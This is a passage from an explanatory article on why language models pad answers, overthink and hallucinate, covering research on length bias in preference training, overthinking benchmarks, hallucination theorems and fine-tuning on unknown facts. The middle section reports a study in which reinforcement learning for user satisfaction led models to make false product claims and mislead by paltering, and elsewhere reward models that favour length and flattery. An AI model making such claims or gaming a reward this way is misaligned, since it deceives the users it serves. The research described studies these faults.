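Recall favours long responses, since extra words can only add matches, yet short responses scored 12 points higher on average. The gap was widest on research papers, where concise responses scored 63% and verbose ones 42%. Short responses did better in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. Some exceptions were large. On questions that required combining several passages, Claude 3 Haiku scored 58% when verbose and 49% when concise. The scoring is crude, giving "Pig, donkey, rabbit" no credit for the rabbit because the reference answer says "bunny".

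The gap compares answers to different questions, and a hard question may make a model both wordier and more often wrong, so the gap does not show that shortening an answer makes it more accurate. Government Technology's *Do requests for short answers make AI chatbots hallucinate more?* reports that Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, found models more likely to hallucinate when the prompt asked for a short answer than when it was neutral. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues always asked for brevity and compared the responses, whereas Giskard varied the request. One plausible reason for Giskard's result is that correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it.

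### Uncertainty at the first word

To test whether verbose responses go with uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of responses from three open models:

$$\text{Perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The measure used for one closed model compares several sampled answers to the same question and rises when the answers disagree. In all four models, uncertainty increased with response length, with a sharp rise at around three tokens.

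They suggest a mechanism based on the first token. When the model was confident, the answer itself, such as "16.5", was clearly the most likely start. When it was uncertain, the probability was spread over many tokens, and the model started with an uninformative word, such as "Average". An answer can't end there, so the model had to continue.

Suppose a model gives six different numbers a probability of 12% each and gives "The" the remaining 28%. Greedy decoding starts with "The", even though the numbers have a combined probability of 72%. Pipis and colleagues explain loops with the same arithmetic. The evidence for this mechanism in short answers is thin, since Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with an example and do not test it across the datasets.

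The accuracy gap also appeared when models reasoned in steps. On a sample of MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 scored 81% when it kept every step within ten tokens, as instructed, and 56% when at least one step ran over. Better models showed little sign of avoiding the gap. The gap's correlation with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranged from −0.34 to 0.09 across the datasets, and with only 14 models even −0.34 could easily be due to chance.

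The proposed fix is a cascade in which a weaker model answers first. If its response is longer than three tokens, the software discards it and passes the question to a stronger model. With Mistral 7B followed by GPT-4o, 16% of responses were verbose, compared with 54% for Mistral alone and 29% for GPT-4o alone. With Gemma 2 9B followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share was 12%, compared with 37% for Gemma alone and 18% for Gemini alone.

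Much of this improvement comes from having two tries, because a response stays verbose only if both models fail. If their failures were unrelated, multiplying the two models' failure rates on each dataset would give an average of 15% for the first pair and 7% for the second. The second pair's actual rate was well above 7%, which suggests that some questions tend to draw wordy answers from both models, as one would expect if hard questions are part of the cause.

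The cascade can also improve accuracy, because response length is easy to measure and a long response suggests that the model is uncertain. A version that used length to decide which questions to send from Gemma to Gemini scored higher than either model alone. But the method depends on knowing in advance that a good answer is very short, so it would not work for questions that need a paragraph.

### How preference training rewards length

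Long answers can also come from the last stage of training, in which reinforcement learning trains the language model to get higher scores from a reward model. If people choose the longer response somewhat more often than the shorter one, length helps the reward model predict their choices, and it is much easier to detect than correctness. The language model can then raise its score by writing more, whether or not the added text helps the reader.

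*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested each link in this chain with Llama 7B models and three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical questions and answers. RLCD contains conversations in which an automatic method produced both the better and the worse response.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
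| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the fine-tuned model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when length was the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

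The WebGPT data favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward model trained on it gave rewards that correlated strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the model ranked each training pair. For most pairs, its confidence stayed close to zero. Where it was confident, it usually favoured the longer response, including in most of the pairs it confidently ranked wrong. It had apparently learned mostly from a minority of easy pairs in which length was enough to identify the preferred response.

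To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward $\bar R_b$ before and after reinforcement learning within each bin $b$:

$$\text{Non-length gain}=\frac{\sum_b n_b\left(\bar R_b^{\text{after}}-\bar R_b^{\text{before}}\right)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in the bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but only by 0.02 within bins. This result is less precise than it looks because the responses before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a larger penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model, the lengths overlapped more, and 15% of the gain was not explained by length.

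They also replaced the reward model with a formula that considers nothing but length:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

For WebGPT, the target length $L$ was 156 tokens, so a response of 78 tokens earned a reward of 0.5 and one of 156 earned 1. Models trained on this reward did about as well as normally trained ones when each was compared with the original fine-tuned model. The judges were language models simulating human preferences, and they may have favoured longer responses.

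But length alone was not enough to win these comparisons. When the researchers picked the longest of eight WebGPT responses sampled from the fine-tuned model, the chosen responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Training on the length formula produced shorter responses, averaging 118 tokens, that won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model keeps the trained model from simply repeating itself, so it has to lengthen its responses with more description. Some of the added text may therefore have been useful.

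Changes to the reinforcement learning step, such as penalising long responses, reduced the growth in length but did not eliminate it, and sometimes the model stopped improving. Changing the preference data was more promising. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, responses then averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and the judges preferred them to responses from normal training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, so it could barely predict preferences without using length.

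### Separating the two causes

If uncertainty explains the long answers, they should appear mainly where the model lacks knowledge. A reward for length should instead lengthen all answers, including those the model knows well.

A lack of knowledge and a general preference for length each explain something the other can't easily explain. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning more than doubled the average length of responses to the same kind of question. This training taught the model few new facts and is unlikely to have removed many, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the increase well. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the same model under the same instruction answered some questions briefly and padded its answers to others. The padded answers were more uncertain, which a general preference for length does not explain.

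However, Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, and Singhal and colleagues did not measure uncertainty. A better test would sort short questions by how consistently a model answers them before reinforcement learning, then compare the length of its answers before and after. A similar increase on every question would point to the reward as the cause. An increase only on the questions the model had answered inconsistently would suggest that training taught it to add text when it doesn't know the answer. Researchers could also put the correct answer in the prompt, which should remove most of the padding if uncertainty causes it.

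### Fluent text that says little

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to this test, but with false claims instead of length. The experiment used versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B from before and after reinforcement learning for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants, and users asked whether a product had a certain feature. The assistant's private information listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it out.

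When Llama 3 8B had no information about whether the product had the feature, it claimed that it did in 21% of cases before reinforcement learning and 85% afterwards. When the information showed that the feature was absent, the rate rose from 12% to 68%. Training for satisfaction therefore made the model give more false assurances, even when it had the correct answer.

The paper takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. Liang and colleagues measure this indifference with a Bullshit Index. For each statement, they use a multiple-choice question to get the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the statement being true, and record whether its normal response claims that it is true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$). The index is

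$$\text{BI}=1-\left|r_{pb}(p,y)\right|$$

where $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the first and third are true, the correlation is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. A model that sincerely repeats a mistaken belief scores low, so the index separates honest errors from claims made regardless of belief.

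Reinforcement learning raised the index by about 0.29. The models' internal probabilities had not deteriorated to the same extent, so the researchers conclude that the models had become less likely to report the truth rather than less able to identify it. Both models are small and were trained directly to please the user, so the effect may differ in size in commercial systems.

Liang and colleagues also divide misleading text into four categories. Empty rhetoric is fluent but adds nothing, such as the claim that a red car combines "style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say". Paltering uses true statements to mislead, for instance by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Unverified claims are confident statements made without evidence. All four became more common after reinforcement learning, with paltering up by 58% and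 empty rhetoric by 40% in the shopping scenarios.

Another model, o3-mini, assigned these labels. It matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but the raters agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, so the categories are imprecise.

Of the four categories, paltering worsened people's purchases the most after reinforcement learning, by nearly twice as much as before it. Empty rhetoric wasted readers' time but did not measurably worsen their purchases in this setting.

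"Slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text, covers many of the same faults. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it. They reduced the answers to seven features: density (how much information a text contains for its length), relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Three professional copy-editors then marked faults in news articles and in short answers to search queries. All three marked a passage about Roman physicians treating injured gladiators, for example, as irrelevant to its article.

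The editors often highlighted the same passages but disagreed about which texts were slop overall. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. Problems with relevance, density and tone best predicted a "slop" label across all the texts, while factual errors and poor structure best predicted it for the short answers. Editors also marked such faults in articles written by people, so a slop label does not show that a text came from a model.

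Language models were poor judges of slop. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini had the same guide as the editors but labelled only 3% to 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. GPT-5 found just 12% of the texts that the editors had labelled, so it is risky to rely on such models to reward good writing. Shaib and colleagues cite later work by Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), who found that reward models give too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

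Human readers are not a reliable safeguard either. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think that a personable style weakens people's usual suspicion that machines lack intuition and judgement. They also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical. If the people who compare responses for preference training react the same way to style, they will reward a personable response even when its content is wrong.

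### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Reasoning models can write too much before they begin the answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several early reasoning models to solve the sum in the title. On average, these models used 1,953% more tokens than ordinary models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview reached 5 after 39 tokens, then produced twelve more solutions, using 901 tokens in total. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic might change the result.

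Chen and colleagues measured this waste with an efficiency score:

$$\text{Efficiency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{f_i}{T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, and $C$ is the set of problems for which the response contains a correct solution. For problem $i$, $T_i$ is the length of the whole response and $f_i$ is the number of tokens up to the first correct solution. A response with no correct solution adds nothing to the score. The response to 2 + 3 scores 39/901, or 4.3%.

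On three sets of mathematics problems, when a response from QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 contained a correct solution, its first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. Both models produced more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. On a set of competition problems, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest, although its responses to the hard problems were longer.

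The score somewhat undervalues checking, because it counts everything after the first correct solution as waste, even though the model has no guarantee that the solution is correct. Long reasoning also helped on harder problems. On elementary-school questions, QwQ used over four times as many tokens as Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, and scored 97% to Llama's 96%. On the competition problems, with a similar ratio of tokens, it scored 93% to Llama's 75%.

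Chen and colleagues showed that much of the excess was avoidable. They trained QwQ on its own responses after removing redundant solutions, which cut its output on the competition problems by 49% without reducing accuracy.

Later tests covered more than mathematics. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) measured overthinking on simple questions from a range of subjects. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) paired easy questions with hard ones, so that a model could not do well by always reasoning briefly. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 got 97% of the easy questions right but only 32% of the hard ones, and GPT-4o got 95% and 10%. Extra reasoning could therefore improve scores far more on the hard questions than on the easy ones. Models have since become better at telling simple sums from hard problems, and a 2026 retest found that overlong reasoning on arithmetic had declined.

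## Birthdays that appear once in the training data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai. The prompt requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", with the day first. All three dates were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

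Three chatbots also gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. DeepSeek's chatbot said he wrote it at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 said MIT in 2007. He finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Newer models make the same kind of mistake. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes a November 2025 test that asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. Their answers were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, among other things.

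All these chatbots had been through post-training, and part of the researchers' explanation is that developers use grading that rewards guessing. But their main theorem is about base models, and it shows that pre-training alone leads to false statements about certain kinds of fact, even if every sentence in the training data is true.

### Generating is harder than judging

The proof links generating true statements to judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can roughly judge statements, because it assigns a probability to every text. A model that generated only true statements, and all of them reasonably often, would give each a noticeable probability and false statements none. Anyone could then check a statement by looking up its probability. So if a model's probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones, the model can't be generating only true ones.

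Kalai and colleagues make this precise with a test they call Is-It-Valid. They take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into the valid texts $\mathcal V$ and the errors $\mathcal E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and the base model has learned a distribution $\hat p$. Half of the test consists of valid texts, in the proportions given by $p$. The other half consists of errors, all equally likely. The model "judges" a text $x$ to be valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of errors. The theorem is

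$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test it misjudges. The fraction is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is small, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term is

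$$\delta=\left|\hat p(\mathcal A)-p(\mathcal A)\right|$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of texts the model judges to be valid. It compares how often the model generates such texts with how often they occur in real text.

The proof covers both ways the model can misjudge a text. One is to judge a false statement valid. Such a statement makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the judging errors.

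Now suppose the model misclassifies some true statements as errors, and that these make up 20% of real text and therefore 10% of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, the model also gives a total probability of 20% to texts below the threshold. The true statements among them can account for only a little of that 20%, because there are at most $|\mathcal V|$ of them, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. Nearly all of the 20% must go to false statements, so a 10% error rate in classifying again means an error rate of almost 20% in generating.

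The smallest useful example has ten people whose birthdays appear equally often in real text. The training data includes only eight of those birthdays. There are 10 true statements and 3,640 false ones, which puts the threshold at 0.0275%. Suppose the model gives a probability of 10% to each of the eight birthdays it has seen and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other two people. Each of those dates gets 0.0274%, just under the threshold. The model therefore misjudges only the two true birthdays it has never seen, which make up 10% of the test. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, slightly below 20% because the model occasionally guesses the right date.

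### Why better prediction means more guessing

The model in this example could avoid almost all its errors by stating only the eight birthdays it has seen. This is consistent with the theorem only if $\delta$ is large. The table compares the two strategies. The last row is the average prediction penalty from pre-training, measured on new text from the same source.

| | Spreads its guesses | Sticks to what it has seen |
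|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the eight known birthdays | 80% | 99% |
| Probability given to dates for the other two people | 20% | 1% |
| δ | 0 | 0.19 |
| Lowest error rate the theorem allows | 19.7% | 0.7% |
| Actual error rate | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| Average penalty | 3.48 | 3.91 |

The cautious model is far more truthful but predicts new text less well. New text will mention the other two people a fifth of the time, and the cautious model receives a large penalty each time because it nearly ruled them out. Pre-training selects for low penalties, so it favours the model that guesses.

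A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. The term $\delta$ measures how far a model is from a weak form of calibration at a single threshold. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why pre-training makes $\delta$ small. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text in $\mathcal A$ by a number $s$, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to 1. If the average penalty was $\mathcal L(\hat p)$, it becomes

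$$\mathcal L(\hat p_s)=\mathcal L(\hat p)-p(\mathcal A)\log s+\log\big(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(\mathcal A)\big)$$

At $s=1$, where nothing has changed, the slope of this function is $\hat p(\mathcal A)-p(\mathcal A)$, which has size $\delta$. So if $\delta$ is not zero, a small change to $s$ lowers the penalty, which means training had not minimised it. The argument requires a network flexible enough to make this adjustment. It also uses the penalty on new text, since pure memorisation would score better on the training data.

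OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also provides some direct evidence. It compared the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The two matched closely after pre-training and much less closely after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), the earlier paper on which the theory builds, reprints these plots but points out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over the statements a model generates.

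### The singleton rate

The ten-person example works because two birthdays were missing from the data and could not be inferred from the rest of it. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Their example is a sentence about a woman who "had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A good predictor should give sentences like this some probability, since a phone keyboard ought to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model makes one up, with a random name, food and place, it will almost certainly be false. For systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, a model can learn the rule and apply it to numbers it has never seen, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong.

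How often a base model errs on arbitrary facts depends on how much is missing from its data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one birthday mention at random, the chance that the person appears nowhere else in the data is exactly the share of mentions that are the only one for their person. A new mention is much like the removed one, so the same share estimates the chance that it will be about someone not in the data.

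Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

$$\text{sr}=\frac{|\mathcal S|}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\mathcal S$ is the set of questions that the data answers exactly once.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once. The other 80 million are about 4 million better-known people, with 20 statements each. The singleton rate is a share of statements, so it is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%, even though five in six of the people are singletons.

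If users ask about birthdays in the same proportions, about 20% of the base model's answers will be wrong. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\geq\;\text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has, here 364. With 100 million examples and a $\delta$ of zero, the last two terms take off 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and the guaranteed error rate is 18%. The formula needs a lot of data. With a million examples it guarantees only about 8%, and with a thousand it guarantees nothing. The researchers also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is, with the same high probability, no more than slightly above the singleton rate. In the example its limit is 20.1%.

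That calibrated model memorises every birthday in its data, including those of the 20 million people who appear once, so its errors are all about people who are missing from the data. The number of people who appear once matters because it indicates how many others are missing. A real network may also fail to memorise a date it has seen once, which would add errors.

The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training set. Kalai and Vempala give reasons to think the share of one-off facts is not tiny. Public meeting notes and similar pages contain many details that appear nowhere else, and developers remove duplicates from their data. In many kinds of data where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear once also stays roughly constant as the collection grows, so collecting more text may not reduce it much.

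The theory fits the broad pattern of what models get right. They rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, or the capital of a country, which appears many times in the data. The bound is low for such facts, though that alone does not guarantee accuracy.

The bound still holds when the training data includes "I don't know", which the 2025 version of the theorem allows for and Kalai and Vempala's does not. This is because a calibrated model learns how often writers say "I don't know" in answer to a particular question. An obituary writer knows the date and prints it, so the model learns that obituaries contain a date and produces one, even though it lacks the writer's knowledge.

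### Tests with controlled data

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 statements from the film database IMDb. Each statement gave an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

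That is only half the singleton rate, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate. Some of these errors probably came from the weakness of the bigram model, which can combine half of one film's entry with half of another's. Fine-tuned versions of T5 and GPT-2, two older language model families, showed the same relationship on invented biographies.

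Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated. Late in the fine-tuning of T5-Small, they showed the model 5% of the training examples ten times each. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on particular facts stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. This is the same tradeoff as in the ten-person table, with the model relying more on what it has learned best.

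However, the remedy depended on timing. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, but repeating them late increased it. A large $\delta$ removes the guarantee of errors but does not make a model more truthful. The paper's listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, have initials and affiliations that match Kalai and Vempala, so the paper is not a fully independent check on their theory.

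### Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK

Missing facts can't explain every error. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, which can be counted from the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7.

The researchers attribute this to the model being poorly suited to the task. Language models receive tokens rather than letters, and DEEPSEEK may be split into the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, wrote the word out letter by letter, checked each letter and got the right answer. Its training data was probably similar, so the difference seems to come from the model.

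The same theorem covers these errors. If $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is the lowest rate of misjudged texts that any model of a given type can reach, then $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ can't be lower, and the type of model sets a floor under the error rate. For questions with $C$ choices and exactly one right answer, the floor does not depend on calibration at all:

$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$$

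Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. For example, a trigram model might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model treats them alike and misclassifies at least half the combinations of prompt and completion ($\text{opt}(\mathcal G)=1/2$). With two possible completions ($C=2$), its error rate is therefore at least 50%, however much text it was trained on.

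The singleton rate probably does not explain invented book and article references. Authors publicise their work, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for making references up. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than databases do. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient explanation for a case that does not fit the prediction.

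Errors in the training data are a more familiar cause of hallucination. Base models can repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions because people wrote them down, and post-training removes some of these. Kalai and colleagues leave such errors out of the mathematics to show that clean data would not be enough to prevent hallucination. They also mention that a model may get an unusual question wrong by following a more familiar pattern, such as when it is asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Other questions are too hard to compute. No practical amount of computing will decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so any specific answer is a guess.

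### Objections to the assumptions

The theory's title claim in 2023 was that calibrated models must hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that hallucination depends less on calibration than on a model's innovation rate, which is the probability that it produces a statement that is not in its training data. If the training data is all true, a model that never innovates never hallucinates. A model that does innovate almost certainly hallucinates, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones and, by assumption, nothing in the data distinguishes them.

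In the ten-person example, the cautious model did well because it stopped making statements about people it had not seen. A model that put all its probability on one random date for each of them would also be miscalibrated, but it would be wrong about as often as the model that spread its guesses. Das and Srivastava also show that more training data can't eliminate hallucination as long as the model keeps innovating. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds had left open the possibility that it could, because without a further assumption the bound is uninformative for very large datasets. Das and Srivastava's result refines Kalai and Vempala's theory without contradicting it, since a calibrated model with many facts missing from its data has to innovate.

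The framework defines a fact as whatever the source of the training data might contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never include therefore counts as a hallucination.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to a different assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Since nearly all of them are false, any given one would have almost no chance of being true, and a model could never discover anything. Scientists, however, can often tell that some untested ideas are more promising than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of candidates that the data makes plausible without settling. If the candidates a model proposes have an average probability $\gamma$ of being true, then

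$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected hallucinations on the frontier}}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.5$ the model makes one discovery for each false proposal, and at $\gamma=0.1$ it makes one for every nine.

In one test, researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more one-off facts consistently led to more discoveries. The variety that leads a model to guess can therefore also improve its guesses, so one-off facts are not simply a defect to remove from the data.

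Kalai and Vempala anticipated part of this objection. They restricted their claim to arbitrary facts and noted that models should hallucinate less about people whose lunches are predictable. Nothing about a person's name makes one birthday more plausible than another, so the frontier makes little difference to the birthday example, though it matters much more for chemistry.

The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when they do not. If users ask about obscure people more often than the web mentions them, the error rate would be higher than expected from the singleton rate. In the theory, a biography with one false date and a biography that is false throughout each count as one error. The theory does not cover ambiguous questions, such as one about "phones" from someone who means landlines.

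### Proofs that every model must err

Claims that hallucination is inevitable often rest on a different kind of proof. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli used diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of computation, to show that language models must give wrong answers to infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues restate the result in a slightly stronger form in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

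In this setting, a language model is any computer program that takes a text and returns a text. It is possible to number all such programs, and all possible inputs. The proof then builds a set of correct answers that defeats every program:

1. For input 1, rule out whatever program 1 would answer. Everything else is correct.
2. For input 2, rule out the answers of programs 1 and 2.
3. Continue in the same way, so that for input 100 the answers of programs 1 to 100 are all wrong.

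Every input still has correct answers, because the procedure rules out only finitely many of the infinitely many possible texts. But program 7 is wrong on input 7 and every later input, and every other program is likewise wrong from its own number onwards. The argument doesn't depend on architecture or training data, so improving them can't prevent these errors.

This proof uses an artificial "truth" designed around what the programs would output, so it does not show that any real subject, such as birthdays or chemistry, behaves like this.

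Suzuki and colleagues accept the proof but argue that it can't explain the hallucinations people meet in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that half of all inputs are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on. There are infinitely many inputs longer than 20 characters, but together they come up only about once in a million times, so almost nobody would notice if a model were wrong on all of them.

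They prove that, with enough good training data and some advance knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired. They conclude that when real models hallucinate often, the data or the algorithm is at fault. The amount of data needed may be very large, because the result assumes nothing about the structure of language that would let a model generalise from one input to another. The result fits well with the birthday theorem, since the singleton rate would fall to zero if the data grew until every birthday had appeared many times, though any real training set is far smaller than that.

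None of these results prevents a model from abstaining. In the diagonal proof, "I don't know" is one possible output. A program that always gives this answer fails only because the construction defines the answer as wrong on input after input. If abstention always counts as acceptable, that program never hallucinates and the proof no longer works.

The birthday theorem counts abstention as valid. A model that always abstains has an error rate of zero, and the bound still holds because its $\delta$ is very large. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not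 inevitable, because models can abstain. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that post-training could in principle reduce the rate to zero.

A model can easily avoid giving false birthdays by abstaining on every question, but it would then be useless. A useful model has to give Einstein's birthday and decline to give Kalai's, so it needs some internal signal of which dates it has learned.

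## Fine-tuning a model on facts it did not know

Post-training can add errors that the base model did not make. The contractors who wrote example answers for InstructGPT presumably knew some things that GPT-3 had not learned, and supervised fine-tuning raised the probability of their answers whether or not the model had learned the facts in them. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested in a 2023 talk that this might teach a model to state facts it has no grounds for.

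Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts makes it get familiar ones wrong. Researchers have since reproduced the effect and found ways to prevent most of it, but its cause is still disputed.

### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

The experiments used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions generated from the database Wikidata. To find out what the model already knew, Gekhman and colleagues asked each question with ten prompts. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question.

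| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
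| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Every training set had 6,142 questions, but the share whose answers the model did not already know varied from none to all. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pre-training. In these studies, a "hallucination" is a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. This definition excludes errors the base model already made, such as most invented birthdays.

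### What learning the unknown facts costs

The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When half the examples were known and half unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0% within the first ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and accuracy had dropped to 38.8%. With only unknown examples, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on the test questions that the base model had known best.

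Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results from all stages of training:

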